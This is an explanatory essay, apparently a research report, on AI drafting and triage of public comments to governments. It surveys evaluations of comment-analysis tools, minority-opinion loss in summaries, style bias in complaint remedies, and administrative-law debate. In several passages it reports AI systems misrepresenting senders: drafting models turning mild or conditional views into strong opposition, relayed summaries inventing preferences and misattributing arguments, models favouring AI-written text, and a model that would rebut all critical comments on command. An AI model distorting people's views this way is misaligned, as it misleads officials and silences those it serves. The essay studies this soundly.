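Some sincere senders disclose their use of AI. Asia News Network's *AI-generated text undermining societal norms in Japan* describes a person who sent the government a comment of about 4,000 characters on intellectual property and said that ChatGPT had written part of it. A ministry official said this was not illegal and that each agency could decide whether to consider such opinions.

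Even a detector that identified AI text perfectly could flag mostly genuine comments. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are forged, and that half of the forgeries and a fifth of the genuine comments contain AI text. The detector would flag 50 forgeries and 180 genuine comments, so nearly four in five flagged comments would be genuine, and it would miss the other 50 forgeries. A flagged comment would still be about twice as likely as the average comment to be a forgery, but that difference would disappear if genuine senders used AI as often as forgers do.

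Real detectors also make mistakes. Some wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. If an agency used those detectors to reject comments, it would silence some of the people who already find it hardest to be heard.

Lawmakers also have to choose between asking who sent a message and asking whether AI wrote it. A California bill, SB 1159, which State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, would clarify that AI systems do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws. That wording concerns who is speaking, so it seems not to affect the rider's chatbot letter. But Planning Magazine also describes the bill as letting agencies ignore feedback generated by AI. If an agency judged messages by whether AI wrote the text, it could discard the rider's letter and keep a forgery typed by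 hand.

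## What AI sorting and summarizing keeps and discards

After dealing with forgeries, the county still has to read the genuine comments on the bus route. Suppose there are 5,000, and it uses software to process them. One is from a hospital cleaner who sent the drivers' union's standard letter under her own name and added a few lines at the end. She writes that she finishes work at eleven at night and could accept the closure if the county kept the last bus. She also says that the rear door closed on a boy's arm last week, and that the driver said he had reported the fault twice.

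Her lines contain an issue nobody else has raised, a conditional position, and a possible emergency. The software could lose each of them at a different step.

### One letter in six steps

The software first groups near-identical letters so staff can read one and count the rest. If the union's letter has 400 words and the cleaner added 40, about 91% of her text matches hundreds of other letters. A program that treats any match above 90% as a duplicate would group her letter with them, and nobody would read the 40 words she added.

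Next, the software gives each comment a topic and a stance. Erickson (2026), in an overview of AI tools for processing public comments, lists the stances as pro, neutral and oppose. The cleaner's letter opens with the union's arguments, so the software would probably label it "oppose" and drop her offer of a compromise. If 300 people had made the same offer, the county would see 300 more opponents. Night shifts have no topic of their own, so the software would file that part of her letter under "timetables" or "other".

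Software can also build its categories by clustering similar comments, which may reveal an issue that officials hadn't expected, but an issue raised by only one person won't form a cluster. The British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes trying a clustering method that ignores groups smaller than a set percentage of the data. With a minimum of 1%, at least 50 of the 5,000 commenters would have to mention night shifts for the method to find the issue.

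A summary has room for only some of what remains, usually the most common points. This can remove a whole subject, because different groups raise different concerns. *DOCKET* (2026) found that in US rulemaking, companies mostly raise costs, law firms raise the agency's legal authority and labor unions raise safety, while no single group raises every concern. A summary that dropped a few union comments could therefore omit safety entirely.

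Ranking by urgency doesn't delete any letters, but if staff have time for only the top 200, the rest go unread. The cleaner mentions the door calmly and at the end of her letter, so a program that judges urgency by tone might rank it low. Staff also can't rely on the software to flag doubtful cases. The Department for Transport found that its models assigned almost complete certainty to every classification it tested, including ones that human reviewers thought were wrong.

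In the last step, the system drafts a reply. If it has filed the cleaner's letter as opposition, the reply will thank her for her views on the closure. She may notice that it doesn't address the door, but she would have to write again to correct the mistake. If the reply is fluent and specific enough, she may assume that someone at the county read her letter.

A better summary can't restore lines the software has already discarded as duplicates. One official Erickson quotes avoids this by using AI only as an "indexing tool" that shows where in the letters to look, then reading the original, which preserves the sender's conditions and reasons. But a search finds only what someone thinks to look for, and nobody at the county would search comments on a route closure for mentions of a faulty door.

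### Agreement between AI and human analysts

People also lose information when they sort thousands of comments, so software should be compared with human sorters. The best figures come from Britain, where the government runs about 600 public consultations a year. The Department for Transport built a tool called CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, and a government team called the Incubator for AI built a similar one called Consult. Both tools draw up a list of themes from the responses, let officials revise it, and mark which themes each response mentions.

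In CAT, a language model reads the responses several times in shuffled batches and proposes themes, and a further step merges overlapping ones. Officials check the list of themes against a random sample of responses. Several models then vote on which themes each response mentions. The department estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. CAT also processes every response, while human analysts sometimes analyze only a sample in very large consultations.

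In a blind test on 11 questions, people and CAT analyzed the same responses separately. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people found, or 75%, but only 57% on the hardest question. Half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human list. Some may have been real points that people missed and others may have been made up by the model, but the test can't show which. In live use, CAT's first list contained 90% of the themes on the final list, but officials had produced the final list by editing CAT's.

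The results for marking responses show a similar gap. The department used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed themes and wrongly added ones. CAT scored 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 on live questions, where reviewers corrected its answers. The two tests used different questions, so reviewers' willingness to accept the software's suggestions may not explain the whole gap, but the blind score is the safer guide. Even in the blind test, CAT was given the human list of themes. In an earlier study cited by the department, models also had to come up with the themes, and the best score was 0.45, because a model can't mark a theme that is missing from its list.

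In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed Consult's answers for a consultation on disability benefits. Like the Department for Transport, the Incubator measured how well people agreed with each other.

| Test | Agreement between people | Agreement between AI and people | Had people seen the AI's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT and crowd workers, eight questions | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 | No |
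| CAT and department researchers, one question | 0.77 | 0.60 | No |
| CAT and social researchers, survey of Kharkiv residents | 0.75 | 0.92 | Yes, when compared with CAT |
| Consult and reviewers, disability benefits | 0.71 | 0.82 | Yes |

The CAT figures are kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance, and the Consult figures are F1 scores, so these scores can't be used to compare the two tools.

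CAT agreed with crowd workers slightly more than the workers agreed with each other. But on the one question that the department's own researchers marked independently, the researchers agreed with each other considerably more than CAT agreed with them. The comparison between researchers covers only 50 responses, but it is the closest test of CAT against the skilled analysts it would replace. The department also reports raw agreement of 92%, which is high mainly because each response leaves out most themes. If the presence and absence of a theme count equally, agreement falls to 72% between CAT and people and 70% between people.

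The Consult result is less impressive than it looks, because every reviewer began with Consult's answer and changed whatever they disagreed with. They left 73% of answers alone. If two reviewers each changed a random 27%, both would leave the same answer alone only 53% of the time. They would then agree with Consult more than with each other even if they had let many poor answers stand. (In practice, pairs of reviewers gave identical answers 65% of the time, so they probably made some of the same corrections.)

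But reviewers changed 40% of the tool's answers when Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The disability consultation also included responses from a campaign, some of which described what losing a benefit would do to someone's life. On the campaign responses, Consult at first scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. Personal accounts may be hard to sort into policy themes, whether a person or an AI does it. In a later round, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer, so these scores can depend heavily on how the test is run.

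### Rare themes and minority opinions

The averages mostly reflect common themes. The Department for Transport calculates how many responses officials should read when they check CAT's list. Its worked example assumes that every main theme appears in at least 5% of responses. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, the calculation gives a sample of 120. That sample will almost certainly include any one theme that 5% of people raise. But it has about a 55% chance of missing a theme raised by 25 of the 5,000 people, and a 98% chance of missing the cleaner's report of the faulty door.

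CAT also looks for rare points that matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights". The department reports that CAT found 90% of them. But officials produced the final list by reviewing CAT's own suggestions and the random sample, so a rare point in neither could not count as a miss, and the true figure may be much lower.

In the Consult test, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above" because they made a substantive point that no theme covered. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as a sign that the list wasn't missing any common themes. Still, 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and only the reviewers could flag them, since Consult had no "None of the above" option. The Incubator also checked whether Consult's mistakes changed the ranking of themes, and found that the average theme moved by half a place. It left out themes below 5%, reasoning that they matter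 less to the overall picture. This makes sense for judging what most people think, but it wouldn't help anyone find a point that only a few people raised.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries represent minority opinions. For each of two questions, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Language models summarized all 1,000 opinions. A separate model, trained on 3,600 sets of human judgments, scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion.

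Every summarizing model did worse for people who thought they were in the minority. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI is changing people's lives. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality.

The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions. Of all the opinions in either minority group, fewer than 10% were in both, yet most models represented the unusual opinions less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. People who felt they were in the minority often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, for example by saying that they needed more data about tariffs. One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race, and the person who wrote it did not feel in the minority at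 all. A summary can therefore lose an opinion because it is rare or because it is tentative, and the cleaner's offer to accept the closure on one condition is both.

The scores correlated only moderately with human judgments (about 0.48), and the scoring model might rate unusual opinions lower whatever the summary included. The study also doesn't compare the models with people summarizing the same opinions, who would also have to leave out most rare points. The study is good evidence that summaries favor common views, but it can't show that AI does this more than a staffer would.

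A possible remedy is to have the model estimate how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this can help larger models cover minority opinions better but works less consistently with smaller ones.

### One complaint in 36 styles

Triage AI may also decide what a sender gets, so the way people write could affect the outcome. Colin Priest of UNSW Sydney tested for this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* with a matched-guise test, which varies a message's style but not its facts and checks whether the decision changes.

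Priest took complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrite every one in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. The models were told to keep every fact. Each model then decided whether each of its own rewrites warranted money, some other remedy or nothing. A third system, Jev, which gives a probability for each outcome, judged both models' rewrites. Priest set out the main hypotheses in advance and tested them on 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier analysis.

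On average, the groups did almost equally well. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but no gap in the share that won money was larger than 0.5 percentage points. Urban, suburban and rural styles made no detectable difference. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from the exploratory stage, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low status with GPT-4o-mini. That gap is small in absolute terms, but it means complaints in the low-status style won money about 8% less often than those in the high-status style.

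Decisions on individual complaints were less consistent. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded money to some of the 36 versions and not to others.

The average gap between groups can be small even when individual decisions are unsteady, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose rewriting 1,000 complaints in a different style turns 20 refusals into refunds and 18 refunds into refusals. The refund rates for the two styles differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but 38 people have received a different decision.

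Most of this instability has little to do with social style. The choice of rewriting model explained 47% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money among versions of the same complaint. The intended style explained 1.6%, counting only effects that appeared with both rewriting models. GPT-4o-mini also changed 2.8% of its remedies when it judged identical texts again on a later date.

The rewrites did not always keep the facts, which could have caused some of the disagreement. Two other models checked a sample for changes that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other flagged 11.7%. But leaving out the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in that sample only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

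Priest also checked that the systems responded to facts, using two edited versions of each of 200 complaints. One version added a documented bank error and a loss in dollars, and the other made the problem the customer's own fault or something they had agreed to. The difference in outcome between the versions was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. These edits were drastic, and the ratios compare their effects with average gaps between groups, not with the changes in single cases. The results are good evidence that decisive facts affect the outcome, but they don't show that subtler facts, such as the condition in the cleaner's letter, would too.

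If differences in style cause the gaps, removing those differences before the decision should help. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 of the complaints in one plain, polite, chronological style. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, and the systems remained about as sensitive to the facts. But Jev, which had scored older and college-educated styles slightly higher, scored them lower by almost as much after the rewriting. A repeat with GPT-4o-mini on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the improvement.

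Rewriting did not clearly make individual decisions more consistent, perhaps because the system's decisions also depend on the wording of the rewrite. Priest also tried rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking a majority vote. Disagreement about money fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, a change that could be due to chance.

A person with a strong complaint can therefore expect these systems to recognize it in most styles, but an irrelevant phrase may decide a less clear-cut case. The audit doesn't show whether human staff would be more consistent, and Shin and colleagues found in experiments that people also respond to polish. Because models wrote all the versions, comparing them can't show whether the systems favor AI-written text over a person's own.

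### Whether an agency has considered a comment that only AI read

In the United States, an agency that overlooks a comment may be breaking the law. The Administrative Procedure Act requires many federal agencies to invite public comments on proposed rules and consider them. Levin explains that courts long treated an agency's failure to respond to comments as evidence that its rule was unreasonable. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty in itself, writing in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

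The duty covers significant comments, however rare they are. A tool could accurately report every theme that appears in more than 5% of comments and still cause an agency to miss the one comment from an engineer who had found a flaw in the agency's calculations.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is already trying such tools. In 2025 it said it might use AI to help read and respond to comments (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*). One of its regional offices is piloting generative AI that summarizes comments and drafts responses, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence* describes another tool, not yet in use, that would identify "substantive material" in comments. That tool would do part of the legal work, because whether a comment has substance largely determines whether the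 agency must answer it.

Lawyers disagree about whether having AI sort and summarize comments counts as considering them. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency probably can't leave the reading to a model and approve whatever it produces. They cite a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. The warning was about summaries by human staff, but the same reasoning could apply to software. They also argue that an agency would have to explain why it trusts the model, as it already must for mathematical models. They criticize a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, that allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment. At that rate, reviewing the 20,000 emails about Southern California's gas appliance rules would take about three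 minutes.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect the law to constrain agencies much less. They point out that the act doesn't forbid computational tools, and that agencies often hire contractors to read and summarize comments. They think a court will look at the final rule and the reasons for it, and is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI if these deal properly with the significant comments. They add that a judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons might be swayed by learning that AI helped produce them.

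The disagreement is partly about whether considering a comment means reaching a well-informed decision or having a person think about what the comment says. If it means reaching a well-informed decision, the question is largely how accurately AI sorts and summarizes comments, and better tests on rare and significant comments could help settle it. If a person has to think about the comment, even a perfect summary and reply might not be enough.

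Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, gives a practical reason for having a person do the thinking. An official who has to write an answer to a critic may discover that the critic is right. A staffer told to rebut a comment may also develop doubts while drafting, whereas a model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will probably just do it. The agency could then publish longer and more individual replies than ever without anyone there having read even the best comments in full. Corcoran (2023) includes "the right to be taken seriously" among the purposes of public comment, alongside accuracy, accountability and democratic legitimacy.

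Human officials don't always meet this standard either. Jones and Ünel write that agencies essentially finish their rules before they ask for comments, and that many commenters write mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. Aida accepts that officials can be too attached to their own proposals, but thinks heavy use of AI could make this much worse.

Aida wants agencies to disclose when they use AI on comments, and perhaps which models and prompts they use. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Even without disclosure, opponents of a federal rule can usually read the public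 comments and look for a significant point that the agency never answered. Mail to a congressional office is private, so if a summary left out the letter about the van, nobody outside the office could find out.

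## What happens when AI handles both ends

A mother types into a chatbot, "Not sure about closing the 14. Could live with it if my son can still get to college by half eight." She asks it to turn this into a letter to the county.

The chatbot writes a 300-word comment that opens with her "strong opposition" to the closure. It describes the route as a lifeline for vulnerable residents and argues that closing it would increase traffic and emissions and hurt local shops. One sentence near the end mentions "my son's access to education". She sends the comment, and the county's triage AI reduces it to one line: "Opposes closure; concerned about vulnerable residents, the environment and the local economy."

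Every reason in that line came from the drafting AI. The letter is persuasive and the summary describes it fairly, but her doubt and her condition are gone. Her note was only nine words longer than the summary, so the county could have read it in about the same time and learned what she wanted.

The more points a chatbot adds to a letter, the more likely a later summary is to leave out the sender's own. Suppose the letter makes ten points and only two are hers. A summary that kept three points at random would have a 47% chance of including neither of hers. Her chances are worse with real summaries, because they favor common points and the chatbot adds the same points to other people's letters. If the chatbot mentions emissions in 2,000 of 5,000 letters, the county may conclude that the environment is a leading concern, even if few riders raised it themselves.

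A triage AI can read 300 words almost as easily as 20, but it can't tell which points are padding. Some riders do care most about emissions, and the chatbot may write them nearly the same letter as riders with other concerns. Once two different notes have become the same letter, no later step can separate them. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), a position paper, calls this pattern of padding and summarizing "communication theater".

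No study seems to have followed real people's preferences through both AI drafting and AI triage in a working civic channel, so nobody knows how often what happened to this letter happens to others. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from channels where researchers could observe AI at only one end.

### Firmer positions and milder feelings

The closest laboratory test is in *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument for that position. In a separate call, the same model read the argument and chose which of the five positions the argument expressed. The researchers did this 100 times for each position on 112 propositions.

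With the standard instructions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. Guessing would recover it 20% of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered it 59% of the time and failed mostly on mild views. It recovered each strong position at least 98% of the time, but "agree" only 15% of the time and "disagree" only 14%. Across the models, most errors turned a mild position into a strong one, a neutral position into an opinion, or a position into its opposite.

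The test is strict, since reading "agree" as "agree strongly" counts as a complete failure and the line between them is vague. The model also received only a position, whereas the mother gave a reason that a careful drafting AI could have used to show how mild her view was. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work and let it reason for longer, the score rose to 77.5%. Still, hesitant people have more reason to worry than committed ones when AI both writes and reads their feedback.

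Tone, by contrast, seems to become harder for AI to read after AI polishes a message. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026), four small open-weight models polished messages that people had already rated for hostility, politeness, distress and other qualities. Other models then estimated those qualities from the polished text. After Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, the estimates kept 98% of their accuracy on topic and 86% on distress, but only 42% on hostility. Training a model specifically on polished text recovered just 39% of the lost information about hostility, because messages that had differed greatly now read almost the same. Qwen3-14B, which changed far fewer words, preserved at least 94% of the accuracy on every social quality tested, so the damage depends on how heavily a model edits.

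The two findings are compatible because a letter can argue a position more firmly while sounding less angry. Röttger and colleagues found both effects when people read AI-assisted paragraphs. AI could therefore turn a mildly doubtful letter and a furious one into two polite letters of strong opposition before they reach a county.

Chen and Chen also simulated a reader who ranks messages by hostility when half of the senders polish theirs. This reader found 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided, but only 6% of those who polished. Hostility is a poor guide to need, and an office that ranked letters by distress would probably lose less. But if staff treated anger as a sign that something had gone badly wrong, they would mostly find the angry people who had written without help.

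### Passing a message along a chain

A message may pass through more than two systems. A campaign's software might rewrite a letter, a triage AI might shorten it, and a third model might compile the weekly report. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied what happens when a text passes through a model many times, using an AI version of the children's game of telephone. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. Finally, the model rewrote the text for a human reader. They ran 100 chains for each text.

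The researchers tracked 26 details in one text, an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, 8.8 survived. Nearly all of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and rewriting the text for people restored almost nothing, because the model no longer had the details that earlier copies had dropped.

The name of the city always survived. Hedges, percentages and quotations disappeared fastest, with half of each gone within one to three steps. The percentages included a poll in which 62% of residents supported the plan, 27% opposed it and 11% were undecided. Figures for public support, which a public feedback channel is meant to convey, were therefore among the details most likely to be lost.

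The relayed version that the researchers later showed to people kept the 62% but dropped the other two poll figures, so a reader couldn't tell whether the remaining residents were opposed or undecided. In the original, a councilman who opposed the library project called its timeline unrealistic and pointed out that an earlier parks project had gone 40% over budget. The relayed version turned his argument into an unattributed forecast of "a high probability of schedule delays" and possible overruns of up to 40% for the library project.

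Competing viewpoints were often lost too. One text set out three views on how organizations should handle personal data, and an average of 0.9 of them remained, as measured by keywords. Statements about what different people believe tended to become lists of factors to balance. A legislator who reads that a policy involves "three trade-offs" doesn't learn who is on each side.

Two other texts, one about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes and one about a controversial speaker on campus, each combined four arguments. At the end of the chain, the texts retained 25% of the key terms from the more persuasive arguments and 14% of those from the less persuasive ones. They retained arguments for and against equally well, so the model wasn't favoring a side. Persuasiveness made much less difference when an argument went through the chain alone. The environmental argument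 for apartments kept 34% of its terms alone but only 14% when combined with the other three. A model might therefore keep a valid minor point from a letter if it summarized that letter separately, but drop the point if it summarized many letters together.

Rewriting the text for human readers changed its emotions more than relaying it between models did. Ghafouri and Ferrara had one model relay social media posts about moving to a new job, and another identify the main emotion in each. After 100 steps, 94% of the angry posts were still angry and 96% of the anxious ones were still anxious. After a single rewrite for a human reader, only 59% were still angry and 27% still anxious, and most of the posts that changed had become hopeful. A mail report is also a rewrite for a human reader, so this result may be more relevant to a legislator's office than changes that took 100 steps. But the model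 was rewriting texts it had already relayed many times, and it might treat a new letter differently.

The relays could also invent preferences. In one post, someone announced a move to Seattle in a few flat sentences and didn't mention housing. The relayed version listed three areas where the person was looking for a home and added that it had to be near the light rail.

### What readers made of the relayed texts

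Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed people either the original texts or the relayed ones. Readers of the library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly after the original but only 42% after the relayed version, mainly because it no longer contained the answers to two of the four questions. On the other two, 78% and 88% of its readers answered correctly. These readers also noticed that something was missing, and were less likely to say they had enough information to form an opinion.

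In a different experiment, about artificial sweeteners and weight, readers found the relayed texts more credible. On a seven-point scale, the average credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a very hesitant text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a very assertive one. Both originals were deliberately extreme, and the assertive one called its claims "irrefutable fact", so almost any moderate rewrite would have sounded more reasonable. But the relay also changed the hesitant text's "scattered observations" to "recent research", which gave readers a false reason to believe it. The researchers measured credibility and recall on different texts, so they didn't show that people trust the same text more while learning less from it.

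The survival rate of about a third should not be applied to public feedback. The researchers used one model and told it to share only the important parts, which encouraged it to leave things out. Few real messages will pass through even ten systems. The researchers also did not ask the model to expand a short note, the step where the mother's letter first went wrong. The fast losses are the most relevant, because a half-life of one to three steps is short enough to matter in a real channel. But these losses were measured on a single article with only two hedges, two quotations and four percentages.

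### A taste for AI-written text

A triage AI that ranks letters or chooses between them might also favor those that a model wrote. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested five models on pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. They showed each pair in both orders and asked each model which item it would recommend. They also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written which description.

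| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people matters because models could prefer AI text simply because it is better written. In five of the six comparisons, models chose the AI text more often than people did. But only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of item, so the human figures are rough.

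Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for a good model to avoid discrimination by other models, which they call a "gate tax". Text from GPT-4, the stronger model, was chosen more often than text from GPT-3.5, which is consistent with this warning.

The sender may not need the same model as the office, though. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that models favored their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but his calculations use the original public data. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and his review of later work cites tests in which models favored text from their own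 family by 3 to 12 points, so a smaller advantage of this kind remains possible.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with stories. People judged human and AI stories to be similar in quality, with differences on only two of 11 aspects of creativity. A model that judged the same stories gave significantly different scores on all 11 and strongly preferred the AI stories.

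None of these experiments used letters to an institution, but a modest preference could have a large effect on which letters staff read. Suppose half of the county's 5,000 letters are AI-drafted, and the two halves are equally urgent. The triage AI scores letters for urgency but slightly favors AI-drafted ones, so a randomly chosen AI-drafted letter outscores a randomly chosen unaided one 64% of the time. If scores in each half follow a bell curve and staff read only the top 200 letters, they will read about 150 AI-drafted letters and 50 unaided ones. The advantage matters most when staff read only a small share of the letters.

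Human readers may instead penalize people who use AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to a master's program in public policy. Applicants who submitted AI-written essays were admitted less often than comparable applicants who didn't, although AI had improved the quality of the writing. In an experiment, admissions officers could often recognize AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they believed a model had written. People writing to Congress can't tell whether an intern or a chatbot will sort their letters, so they can't know which style will help.

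AI readers may also value different content than human readers do. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 9,000 AI-written and 9,000 human-written reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, and mentioned different strengths and weaknesses. The reviews come from a real decision process, but the two groups may have reviewed different papers, and the scores don't show whether the AI reviewers preferred papers that AI had helped write.

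### One model family at both ends

If riders and the county use models from the same family, the two systems may overlook the same things. Suppose 300 riders would accept the closure on some condition, and drafting and triage together lose the condition in 90% of cases. If the losses are independent, about 30 conditions still reach the county, enough to show that a compromise is possible. But if the models at both ends treat conditions as unimportant, all 300 could disappear. The county would then see 300 firm opponents, and more letters wouldn't correct the error because it is correlated.

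Using the same model to write and read text doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Liu and colleagues did this with each argument, mild positions still got lost. Their result doesn't show whether two different models would do better.

Using a different model to read the letters may help somewhat. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) sent the same instructions to several models and asked each to identify the task it was being given. The models' error rates differed, and their ranking changed from one set of tasks to another. In the researchers' example, a health service asks for urgent cases first, and one model might look for severe symptoms while another looks for cases where time is short.

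However, when Yang and colleagues reworded messages to make misreading less likely, errors fell by 44%, mostly through changes that helped every model. Much of the problem was therefore in the messages, where a second reader would meet it too. If the drafting AI buries the mother's condition in a vague sentence about education, any model might miss it. (Their messages were instructions for tasks, which have a clearer right answer than most letters.)

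Asking a model for its opinions is also an unreliable way to predict the direction of a shared error. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models expressed a positive view of atheism but tended to make posts less favorable to it when improving the writing. A county that asked its triage AI about buses and got a balanced answer would learn little about how the model handles letters about buses.

### How automation on one side encourages it on the other

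Each side's use of AI can give the other side a reason to use it. Suppose a county receives 1,000 letters a week, and its staff can read them all in the 100 hours they have, at six minutes each. If people then start drafting letters with AI, and this doubles both the number of letters and the time needed to read each one, staff can read only 500 of the 2,000.

A woman who relies on the bus would put up to 10 units of effort into a letter if a person were certain to read it. If the chance is only one in four, she would put in up to 2.5. Writing the letter herself takes 5, so she uses a chatbot, which takes 0.1. The county has 1,500 unread letters, so it buys a triage AI that selects 200 for staff to read. The chance that a person reads her letter falls to one in ten, which gives her even less reason to write it herself.

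Neither side can easily reverse this alone. If she goes back to writing her own letters, they enter the same queue as everyone else's. If the county stops using the triage AI, its staff would again have 2,000 long letters to read. Both might prefer the original arrangement, in which staff read 1,000 short letters that people had written with care.

Some experimental evidence suggests that senders write differently when they expect AI to judge their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions for a bonus that depended on a grade from either ChatGPT or a human. Both graded every caption, whichever one set the bonus. ChatGPT gave lower average grades to captions by people who expected ChatGPT to grade them than to captions by people who expected a human. Since ChatGPT graded both groups, the gap must come from what people wrote rather than from a harsher grader. If constituents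 respond in the same way, an office that announces AI triage could receive worse letters. There is little evidence on this, though, and someone about to lose a bus route has more reason to take care than someone writing captions for a bonus.

No study appears to have observed the whole cycle, and institutions don't always respond to AI-written text with more AI. Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation, and some governments limited access to their services. Penalties may not stop people from using AI to write. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, most applicants submitted at least one mainly AI-written essay, even though the program prohibited this and such essays were associated with a lower chance of admission. An applicant who doesn't know about that penalty, or who expects everyone else's essays to be polished, may decide that writing without AI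 is riskier.

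## How to measure the loss in a working channel

The county planning to close the bus route has 5,000 comments, a label from its triage AI for each one, and contact details for most of the people who wrote. It can use these to measure how much is lost in its own channel, without waiting for researchers to study what happens when AI both writes and reads the comments. An ordinary public body could run any of five procedures, though each misses some of the loss.

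| Procedure | What it needs | What it produces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask senders privately | A random sample of senders and their records | A table of stated against recorded positions | Rare facts, and views that a drafting AI had already changed |
| Run test messages offline | Invented messages with known contents and a copy of the triage system | The share of each kind of detail that survives | Problems that nobody thought to include |
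| Vary the style, then the facts | Several versions of the same messages | How far each kind of change moves decisions | Whether any of the decisions are right |
| Reconstruct positions from summaries | Summaries, readers and the senders' true positions | How much a reader can learn from a summary | Anything the readers are not asked about |
| Compare with a survey | A representative survey that asks the same question | Separate estimates of channel loss and of bias in who writes | Errors that cancel out in the totals |

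### Asking 400 senders what they wanted

Suppose the county picks senders at random, contacts them privately and gets 400 answers. An interviewer who hasn't seen the letters asks each person whether they oppose the closure, support it or would accept it on some condition. The interviewer also asks how much the outcome matters to them, from 0 to 10, and what the county most needs to know. Staff then look up what the triage AI recorded. The results (invented here) might look like this:

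| What the sender wanted | Recorded as opposing | Recorded as accepting on a condition | Recorded as supporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 208 | 6 | 6 | 220 |
| Accept on a condition | 54 | 38 | 8 | 100 |
| Support | 4 | 2 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 266 | 46 | 88 | 400 |

The record matches the sender's answer in 320 of 400 cases, or 80%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or about 4 percentage points.

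Of the 80 errors, 62 involve people who would accept the closure on a condition. The AI recorded more than 90% of opponents and supporters correctly, but only 38% of this group. The county would therefore think that 46 of the 400 were open to a compromise, when 100 were.

The same table gives the mutual information between what senders wanted and what the AI recorded:

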